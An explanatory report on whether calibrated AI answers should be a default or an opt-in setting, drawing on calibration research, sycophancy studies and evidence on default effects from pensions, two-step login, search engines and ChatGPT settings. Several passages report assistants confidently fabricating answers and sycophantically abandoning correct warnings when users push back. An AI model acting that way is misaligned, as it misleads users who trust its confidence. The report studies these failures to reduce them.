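# Calibrated AI assistance: default behavior or optional setting?

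## What is calibrated assistance, and by what routes can a user get it?

Calibrated assistance is help that signals uncertainty when it exists, admits ignorance, and does not distort facts to please the user. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. A company can make calibrated assistance the default, or leave users to get it through settings and instructions.

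OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, illustrates the difference with a user who uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model could reply that it looks like ibuprofen, a common pain reliever, or it could say that the label is hard to make out and ask for the name of the drug. OpenAI classes the ibuprofen reply as a violation. Even if the guess is correct, the user has no sign that it is a guess, and may take the pill without looking at the bottle again or calling a pharmacist. OpenAI also rejects a flat "I can't answer that", which is cautious but doesn't help the user.

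Real assistants make the same mistake on harmless questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or admitted ignorance.

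### Measuring calibration

An assistant is calibrated when its confidence, whether stated or implied by its tone, matches how often it is right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual example: a model that claims 80% confidence should be correct roughly 80% of the time. If C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means that Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C at every level of confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single reply cannot show whether an assistant is calibrated.

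Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, says it is 90% sure of each, and gets 70 right. The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of right answers, which here is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. A positive gap means the assistant is overconfident.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, penalizes that gap. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, so the score is 0.25. If the assistant had given the same 100 answers at "70% sure", each right answer would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a total of 21 and a score of 0.21.

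The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap, and this holds in general. If an assistant states the same confidence p for a whole batch and a share q of the answers is right, the score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on accuracy. The second is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence can't improve the score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

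| Confidence stated for the same 100 answers, 70 of them right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | +0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% on all | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

If an assistant gives 70% confidence for each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is perfectly calibrated but of little use, because the user cannot tell which 30 answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that measures based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy give a perfect result to constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, even though right and wrong answers get identical labels. The Brier score also penalizes this failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, so the last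 line of the table scores best.

In practice, too, accuracy and calibration don't always go together. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% scores 0.1875 on average (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best model score, 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105 with 70.5% of the answers right, against 82.7% for Gemini, so the less accurate respondent gave almost equally good probabilities. This comparison is less reliable than the finding that five models did worse than guessing, because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Newer models have since appeared.

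Confidence percentages are rare in ordinary conversation. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to avoid them unless someone asks, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" instead. Calibration applies to these phrases too, so answers that open with "I think" should be right less often than answers stated without a qualifier. Phrases are harder to score than percentages because a researcher must first decide what number "I think" stands for.

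### Abstention and sycophancy

Calibrated assistance includes abstention as well as stated confidence. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when the answer is not known. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, also counts replies that express high uncertainty or point out a flaw in the question. Refusing on policy grounds is different from abstaining. For example, models in the ConfidenceBench trials often declined to recall a particular word from a well-known book, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

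An assistant can abstain often and still be unreliable when it does answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers and about two thirds fewer wrong ones, a large gain for anyone who would have believed the errors. But it still got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong, so users could not assume from its frequent abstentions that the answers it did give to these questions were reliable.

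How confident an assistant should be before it answers depends on the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that awards one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. They show that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a deduction of one point the threshold is 50%, with three points it is 75%, and with no deduction a guess is always worth making. Two assistants with identical confidence can therefore abstain at different rates because their developers penalize errors differently. The right penalty also varies by question, since an invented capacity limit for an elevator does more damage than an invented acronym.

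Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or sound judgment. An assistant may correctly warn against a dangerous drug combination, then approve it once the user insists it is safe. Because the first answer in such an exchange can be well calibrated, a test that stops there will miss the problem.

However, some of this yielding has a different cause. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and recorded how much the answers varied. They then let the model choose an answer, suggested a wrong alternative, and counted how often the model switched. On economics questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when its repeated answers had all agreed and 21.9% of the time when they had not. Across the seven models, the averages were 10.1% and 37.6%. The researchers call a switch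 "pure sycophancy" only if the model's repeated answers had shown no variation.

Their measure of certainty actually measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. The split still matters when choosing a remedy, because training a model to stick to its answers addresses the 5.5%, while much of the rest comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In those cases, saying "I'm not sure" at the outset would have served the user better than firmness.

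### What shapes a reply

Seven layers affect the reply a user gets to a question. Training is the deepest. It affects every user and determines what the model has learned and how readily it guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that training currently favors guessing, because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". The next layer is hidden instructions. OpenAI can insert messages into a conversation, and a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models can add more. Users may be unaware of either.

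A preset personality is a style of reply, such as "Professional" or "Candid", that the user picks from a menu. Users who don't pick one get the standard style. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes finer controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, none of which concerns uncertainty.

Custom instructions are text that the user writes and the assistant applies to every conversation. Free ChatGPT users can write up to 1,500 characters, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. That is plenty of room to ask the assistant to say when it is unsure, but the user has to think to ask.

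Memory consists of facts and past conversations that the assistant stores and uses in later replies, so the user doesn't have to draft anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the roster of "the giants", and the assistant knows which Giants the user means from a stored note that they follow the San Francisco baseball team. Memory can also hold the user's opinions, which makes it relevant to sycophancy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added guidance on how memories should inform replies when it revised the Spec in October 2026.

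In a reasoning mode, the model works through a problem at length before it answers. The user may switch this mode on, or the system may automatically decide how much reasoning a question gets. The last route is the single prompt, the text the user types for a particular question. Asking for candor in a prompt does not always work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

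Training, hidden instructions, the standard personality and automatic selection of reasoning affect every reply without any action from the user, as does memory where it is switched on. Users can also choose another personality, write custom instructions or turn on a reasoning mode manually, but only if they know these options exist. To get the benefit of a well-worded prompt, they must remember to write it every time.

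### Default, opt-in, opt-out and forced choice

A default is what a user gets without changing anything. *Nudging to donate organs* sets out the terms for the alternatives, which are familiar from organ donation. In an opt-in system, people count as donors only if they register, while in an opt-out system they count as donors unless they object. Mandated choice, or forced choice, requires each person to decide. People who stay silent in an opt-out system have accepted the default passively, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want. *Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status* distinguishes this passive acceptance from an active decision to donate.

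Calibrated behavior is opt-in if users get it only by selecting a setting or writing an instruction, and opt-out if everyone gets it until they turn it off. Under forced choice, each new user would have to pick a style before the first answer. A developer could also set a minimum standard of accuracy and honesty that no style setting can lower.

OpenAI's published rules mostly follow the opt-out pattern. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults "overridable starting points" and sorts them by how easily they can be overridden. Only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but context alone can override a guideline, the level meant for matters like tone. In the October 2025 Spec, the section on expressing uncertainty was a guideline. In principle, a user who never asked for overconfident answers could get them because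 the conversation seemed to call for a more casual tone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the two levels still work this way after the 2026 revision.

The total effect of each of these routes depends on how many users it reaches as well as how much it helps each one. Suppose a custom instruction halves the confident errors of everyone who writes it, but only one user in twenty does. If all users ask similar questions equally often, the instruction removes 2.5% of all confident errors. A new default that prevents only a tenth of each user's confident errors removes 10%, four times as many, although it helps each person it reaches much less. Comparing the routes therefore requires separate evidence about how many people each one reaches and whether it works for them.

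## How strongly do defaults hold people outside AI, and when do they fail?

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from American workplace pensions. In a 401(k), an employee pays part of each paycheck into a retirement account, and the employer often adds a matching payment. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs them up at a preset contribution rate and in a preset fund, and they can change either or leave the plan. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied one large US company that switched to automatic enrollment.

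Choi, Laibson and colleagues noted in an early paper that fifteen months after the switch, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires and 11 points higher across the whole company. The company-wide figure is lower because the new rule didn't apply to existing employees, and a default that covers only new hires takes years to reach everyone.

Many of the new hires also kept the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the preset choice as investment advice. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they also warned that automatic enrollment could lower total savings after a few years, presumably because some people who would have picked a higher rate stay at the preset one.

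Comparing people hired at different times is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but a trial in Afghanistan found an effect of similar size. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling them by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50-cent match for every dollar saved would have.

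### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between an opt-in and an opt-out version of the same choice, with 73,675 participants. The opt-out version moved people toward the preselected option by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the average effect was about 27 percentage points, which would be enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 40% to about 67%.

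This is a large effect for a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The researchers compare it with average effects of 0.23 standard deviations for healthy-eating nudges, such as nutrition labels and different plate sizes, and 0.32 for messages that tell households how their energy use compares with other people's.

Individual results varied widely, however. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. An estimated 98% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) reflected real differences between studies instead of chance. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and somewhat worse for environmental choices. But even after the researchers accounted for the type of choice, the study design and the likely psychological mechanism, I² was still 92%. A company planning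 a new default can't count on a 27-point effect, or predict with much confidence how far from 27 points its own result will be.

The average may also be wrong. If studies in which defaults failed are less likely to be published, a pooled estimate comes out too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found the reverse. Their method for filling in missing studies added eight with large effects, which raised the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report replications of a widely accepted effect. A second test found no significant asymmetry in the results, but they urge caution because that test is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

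The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed more than 200 papers on nudges of all kinds, and the average effect fell almost to zero once they corrected for missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The journal trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average and the government trials by 1.4. Most of the government trials tested letters, emails and other messages, so the lower figure doesn't apply directly to defaults, but it is still a reason to treat 27 points as a generous estimate.

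### Two-step login

Two-step login requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a tap on the user's phone. Google long offered it as an opt-in setting. In 2018 a Google engineer, Grzegorz Milka, told a security conference that less than 10% of active accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. Milka said Google had not made it the default because the company feared the inconvenience would drive users away.

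Even people with a fresh reason to want two-step login rarely turned it on. Research by Google and the University of California found that only 3.1% of users who had recovered a hijacked Gmail account enabled it afterwards, according to *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*, a post by the security company Duo.

In 2021 Google started to enroll users in two-step verification (2SV) automatically and announced a plan to add 150 million people by the end of the year (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*). In February 2022, Kim reported that the company had done so and that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% among those users (*Making you safer with 2SV*).

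The enrollment figure is more reliable than the security figure. The technology site 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that the 50% was "compared to those not enrolled", and the two groups differed from the start. Mardini and Kim write that Google was enrolling only accounts that already had suitable backup mechanisms. The owners of those accounts may be more careful about security, so part of the gap may have existed before the change. Google also didn't report how many people turned two-step login back off. Even so, within months the company had given 150 million people a protection that most users had ignored for years, and Kim wrote that Google was happy with users' response.

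### Search engines

Two-step login mostly stays in the background. A search engine is a closer parallel to an AI assistant, because people see its output many times a day and can form an opinion of it. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with US desktop users, 96% of whom relied mainly on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches, and 1,461 people kept it installed until the experiment ended about two months later.

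The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through the steps to set it. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing. Among Bing users, 14% switched to Google, but there were only 32 people in that group. For most Google users, the default was already the search engine they would choose if asked.

Researchers offered a second group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, the researchers sent no instructions. Of those who had switched, 66% still used Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers later asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching too much effort.

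Almost none of the 38% would have chosen Bing at the outset. The same pattern appears more clearly in a third group, whose members could earn money by using Bing for two weeks and then had to choose again without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose it without having tried it. A default can therefore change what people want by giving them experience of something they had underestimated.

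Defaults can also keep people using products they don't prefer. In a model Allcott and colleagues fitted to their data, 34% of users never pay attention to their choice of search engine. The model predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

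The participants were paid survey-takers on desktop computers, younger and better educated than American adults in general. Switching may be harder on a phone.

### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why people keep defaults, and *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) presents all three. The first is effort, because changing a default takes physical steps and deciding whether to change it takes thought. The second is implied recommendation. People assume someone preselected the option because it is good or because most people want it. The third is that the default becomes a reference point, so people treat it as something they already have and judge the alternative by what they would give up.

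To compare the three, Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted one type of light bulb during a renovation and would swap it for another type for free. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when efficient bulbs were installed.

Participants wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They tended to list the advantages of the installed bulb earlier and in greater number, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole default effect. They also rated how much ease and the contractor's apparent wishes had influenced them, but these ratings did not predict their choices. This favors the reference-point explanation, but the test made that result more likely. The swap was free and imaginary, so there was little effort to avoid, and people may be poor judges of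 why they chose something.

In a meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to make the default seem like a recommendation, seem like the status quo, or be easier to choose. Defaults had larger effects when they resembled a recommendation or the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, though few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this. For example, Chile used to let people decline organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarized statement.

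Effort seems to matter more when a decision takes real thought. Blumenstock and colleagues tested several explanations among their Afghan employees and concluded that the default worked mainly because thinking through savings scenarios is tiring and people put it off. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, needed a switching cost of about $250 to reproduce how employees behave in real pension plans. For search engines, Allcott and colleagues estimated a switching cost close to zero and attributed most of the inertia to inattention. The three standard explanations don't quite cover inattention, because a person who never thinks about a setting isn't weighing effort, advice or losses.

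The explanations lead to different predictions about a setting buried in a menu, such as the switch on the social network X that stops the company from training AI on a user's data. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) found that users need five steps to reach this switch, and that apps with such an option do not notify users that it exists.

If people keep a default mainly because changing it takes effort, moving the switch to the first screen should raise uptake considerably, since some people give up at each step. If they keep it because they take it as a recommendation, moving the switch will help less, because users may suppose that the company would have turned the setting on if it were good for them. An explicit recommendation would then work better, provided that users trust the company. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people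 who distrusted whoever had set them.

According to the reference-point explanation, users judge the alternative against the behavior they are used to. Someone used to confident answers may see a hedged answer as less decisive, while someone who started with hedged answers may see a confident one as less candid. A trial period should help here because it changes what the user is used to. If the problem is inattention, a better menu won't help people who never open it, and only a prompt or a new default will reach them.

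### Why the pension effect shrank

*The Edlin factor strikes again*, a 2025 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls automatic pension saving "the crown jewel of the Nudge literature" and reports that its effect has now been cut by 76%. The post refers to *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), which studied nine US companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic increases in the contribution rate, or both. The study compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

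If we extrapolate from employees' first year and assume that 85% of them accept automatic increases, savings rise by 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues measured what people accumulated over time and found a rise of 0.6%. Part of the difference arises because many employees leave their jobs before the employer's matching payments fully belong to them, and departing employees cash out 42% of their balances. Neither has an equivalent for a setting in an app. The rest arises because people outside the default catch up and people inside it leave it, which could happen with any default.

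Many employees who have to sign up for a retirement plan themselves eventually do so. A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that about 25% of these employees participated after one month, 55% after two months and 80% by the twentieth month. Using data from more than 100 US plans and a representative UK panel, Choukhmane likewise found that the gains from automatic enrollment after 12 months had shrunk by 36 months, when the average increase in savings was modest. Automatic enrollment still made savings markedly less unequal, which suggests that it most helped people who would otherwise have saved little.

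Even the remaining gain may overstate the benefit. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter, 2024), a research review, found that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

Two-step login saw no catch-up like the one in pension enrollment, and most Google users still lacked it years after it became available. One plausible reason is that employers match pension contributions, while the benefit of two-step login is the absence of an attack.

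People also leave defaults more often than early work suggested. One early study found that acceptance of automatic contribution increases rose from about 25% to about 85% when they became the default. But for nearly all the plans in that study, the researchers could see only who had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose on the scheduled dates in 21 plans and found that fewer than half of employees accepted the first increase. Acceptance was higher in plans run by Vanguard, an investment company, possibly because the date of each increase was less noticeable. In OregonSaves, a state program, acceptance was 47% among people who had previously been passive.

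Even more people opt out of a demanding default. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan whose default contribution was far above the usual level. Three quarters of employees had opted out within a year.

| Default | Share who stayed with it |
|---|---|
| Pension contribution of 12% of income | 25% after 12 months |
| Automatic pension increases, 21 US plans | 43% at the first increase, 36% at the second, 29% at the third |
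| Automatic pension increases, Vanguard plans | 63% after one year, 63% after two, 60% after three |
| Bing, among Google users paid to switch for two days | 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks, 46% after two months |

### When a default holds

Whether a default holds depends most on how strongly people prefer an alternative. In the search experiment, offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought Bing's share among them to 31%, so many of them had little preference between the two. But offering $25 raised that share only to 74%. A default will keep most people with weak preferences and lose many of those with stronger ones, as happened when the default pension contribution was 12%, more than most employees were willing to save.

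A default also lasts longer when nothing prompts people to reconsider it. A scheduled increase in pension contributions gives employees a reason to reconsider, and acceptance fell with each increase in the 21 plans. The people whom Allcott and colleagues moved to Bing got no reminder, and many forgot. Time to think also weakens defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

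A default also holds only if people lose something by leaving it or gain something by staying. When the UK raised its minimum pension contribution in steps from 2% to 8% of income, opt-outs did not rise significantly. But Choi and colleagues point out that the employer's contribution, which workers lose if they opt out, rose from 1% to 3% of income over the same period. The result therefore doesn't show that people will accept any default that becomes steadily more demanding.

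A careful answering style would only partly meet these conditions. Users have no annual date on which to reconsider it, but they see it in every reply, so anyone who finds it irritating is constantly reminded to change it. The search engine is therefore a better guide than the pension to how long such a default would last. If users instead have to switch the careful style on, two-step login is the closer precedent. Well-hedged answers often help by preventing mistakes, and people seldom search a menu for a benefit they can't see.

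## How many people change the settings of an AI assistant?

In August 2025 OpenAI changed reasoning in ChatGPT from an opt-in feature to a default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, published usage figures from before and after the change. 9to5Mac's *GPT-5 rollout update* (2025) explains that users of earlier versions had to switch by hand between fast models and reasoning models. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router, a program that selects a model for each question. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the selection depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

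On August 10, three days after the launch, Altman wrote on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took this as evidence that very few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o, the standard model at the time, to a more advanced one. The Plus figure is more surprising because these subscribers were paying for better access to OpenAI's models, yet before the launch 93% of them didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day.

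The figures from before the launch show that few people sought a more careful answer when they had to open a menu to get one. Extra reasoning is not the same as calibrated assistance, though, and may or may not improve calibration.

### How much of the rise came from the new default

Altman did not separate questions that the router sent to a reasoning model from questions where the user asked for one. Novelty probably explains part of the rise, since a heavily publicized launch attracts people who want to test the new model, and three days is too short for that to wear off. But 9to5Mac reports that the router was down for much of launch day, which would have lowered the numbers.

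Higher usage limits are a weaker explanation. Altman announced higher reasoning limits for Plus subscribers on the same day as the figures, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announces increasing rate limits for reasoning*, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that he gave the growth in use as his reason. The new limits therefore can't explain growth he had already measured. If anything, the earlier limits had held use down, because Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) says the launch drastically cut what Plus subscribers could use.

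The launch changed both the model available to free users and how they reached it, so their sevenfold rise doesn't measure the effect of the router alone. The earlier figures are easier to interpret because they describe how people behaved once they were used to the menu.

Even after the change, 93% of free users got no reasoning on a given day, presumably because the router classified their questions as not needing it. How many users automatic selection reaches depends on the threshold the developer sets. By contrast, a default for how the assistant expresses uncertainty would apply to every reply.

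Altman's figures are also daily shares, and the share of people who ever choose an option can be much higher. Suppose everyone uses ChatGPT every day and 1% choose a reasoning model each day. After 30 days, the share who have chosen one at least once is still 1% if they are always the same people, but 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) if each day's 1% is a fresh random draw. For Plus subscribers, the same calculation gives a range from 7% to 89%. The true share is probably nearer the lower end, since people who find a feature useful tend to return to it, but a daily figure alone can't confirm this.

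### The withdrawal of automatic selection

OpenAI soon gave users back some manual control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto", which leaves the choice to the router.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions would go to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. Four months after the launch, these users, who had been the least likely to choose a reasoning model, again had to select one themselves if they wanted to use it.

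Gizmodo attributes the decision to cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that it was responding to feedback showing that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations may be right, since reasoning uses more computing power and also makes people wait, which they may resent if they never asked for it.

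When OpenAI withdrew the router, free and Go users also lost a safety feature, The Decoder reports. The router had been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, though a user who disliked the waiting had no reason to know this. OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months. In June 2026, OpenAI made it a setting they could turn on or off, and on September 14 the company retired automatic switching for both plans worldwide (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety purposes, but anyone who wants more reasoning must now select it.

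The table shows the position in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | What happens if the user changes nothing | Extra reasoning the user can select |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant answers from GPT-5.6 Luna | A "Think" button, which gives the same model more time |
| Plus | ChatGPT stays at the selected level | Medium or High |
| Pro | ChatGPT stays at the selected level | Medium, High, Extra High or a Pro model |
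| Business | Instant can add thinking automatically, depending on a setting called "Higher intelligence" | Medium, High, Extra High or a Pro model |
| Enterprise | Depends partly on the organization's administrators | Medium, High, Extra High or a Pro model |

OpenAI does not say there which level a new Plus or Pro account starts on, although most subscribers will probably keep it. OpenAI is also inconsistent across its pages about the free model, which it calls GPT-6 Luna in the October release notes.

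Free users have still gained from changes to the default model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, introduced in August 2026, gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal questions. The test was internal, covered chosen topics, and measured accuracy, not calibration. But everyone on the free plan received the new model automatically, whereas the Think button, added the same month, helps only those who press it.

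The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* casts doubt on whether such controls help, because users largely ignored the earlier model switcher. Altman's figures support that claim for free users. But a button beside the message box is easier to notice than an entry in a menu of model names, so more people may use it.

### People who customize an assistant

People choose a reasoning model for one question or one conversation. A custom instruction lasts, so they need to write it only once, and more of them might do so. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had made lasting changes of this kind.

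The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They invited US and UK residents who reported experience with "social AI", their term for systems, including ChatGPT, that help users and simulate social presence. A screening question asked whether people had personalized an AI companion "in a more permanent way", for example by writing custom instructions or creating their own character. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, 213 (20%) passed.

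That figure is a by-product of recruitment, and several features of the study could have raised or lowered it. Prolific users spend much of their time on websites and are probably more comfortable with settings than the average ChatGPT user. The researchers had also excluded people with no experience of social AI. Those who passed the screening earned £2.25 and those who failed earned £0.10, so anyone who guessed what the researchers wanted had a reason to answer "yes". Some of the 213 had apparently not customized anything. The researchers later removed 16 who seemed to have misunderstood what customization meant and another 28 who appeared to have used AI to write their answers.

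The wording, by contrast, lowered the figure, because someone who had told ChatGPT to keep its work emails short might not think of it as a "companion" and would answer "no". The researchers also screened out everyone who answered "maybe" or "not sure". The question covered custom-built characters and assistants as well as custom instructions, so the result doesn't measure the uptake of any one feature. It suggests that only a minority make lasting customizations, even among people who are fairly likely to have tried customizing, but it doesn't show whether the share among all users is 5% or 25%.

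The remaining 169 participants explained in their own words why they had customized an assistant, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes. Most people gave several reasons.

| Reason for customizing | Share of the 169 participants |
|---|---|
| More useful and efficient help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
| A more, or less, humanlike assistant | 14% |
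| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of themselves | 10% |

Two of these themes overlap with calibrated assistance. People in the "trust and reliability" group wanted accurate and consistent answers, and some asked the assistant to cite credible sources or admit when it didn't know something. Others in this group wanted privacy or a stable tone, so the theme is broader than calibration. People in the "pushback" group wanted honest criticism instead of agreement. One complained that recent models "tend to agree that everything I do is both correct and insightful" and that instructions to stop had little effect.

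The percentages correspond to about 41 people for trust and 32 for pushback. Together, the two themes account for between 41 people, if the groups overlapped completely, and 73, if they didn't overlap at all. That is 4% to 7% of the 1,071 people who started the survey. These numbers are rough, and Skjuve and colleagues warn against reading much into percentages from a qualitative study. But the 4% to 7% range is a better guide to the demand for calibrated settings than the 20%, most of whom wanted faster help or better company.

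### Custom instructions, study modes and parental controls

Comparable figures for custom instructions and preset personalities are hard to find, although developers could easily count both. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared heavy users who had written custom instructions with heavy users who hadn't, so the company can tell the two groups apart. It also publishes aggregate data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, such as how many messages people send and how use varies by region.

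The most useful missing number is the share of weekly users who have a saved instruction telling the assistant to be candid about uncertainty. The share with any custom instructions would be easier to publish, but it would give only an upper limit because it includes people who asked for other things, such as shorter paragraphs or British spelling. For preset personalities, the equivalent is the share of weekly users who have switched from the standard style, broken down by the style they chose.

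Academic studies are only partial substitutes. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users about memory and custom instructions in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, but reported no percentages for either. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 17 of 20 participants were familiar with personalization in ChatGPT, but only 12 knew of features such as memory or Temporary Chat. Twenty people are too few for an estimate, but it is plausible that more people know about personalization in general than know about the controls for it.

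*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) has far more data on memory. Of 7,051 occasions when ChatGPT stored something about a user, only 4.64% followed a direct command from that user. In the rest, ChatGPT extracted the information from ordinary conversation by default. The percentage counts stored items, not people, so many users could have given a command at least once.

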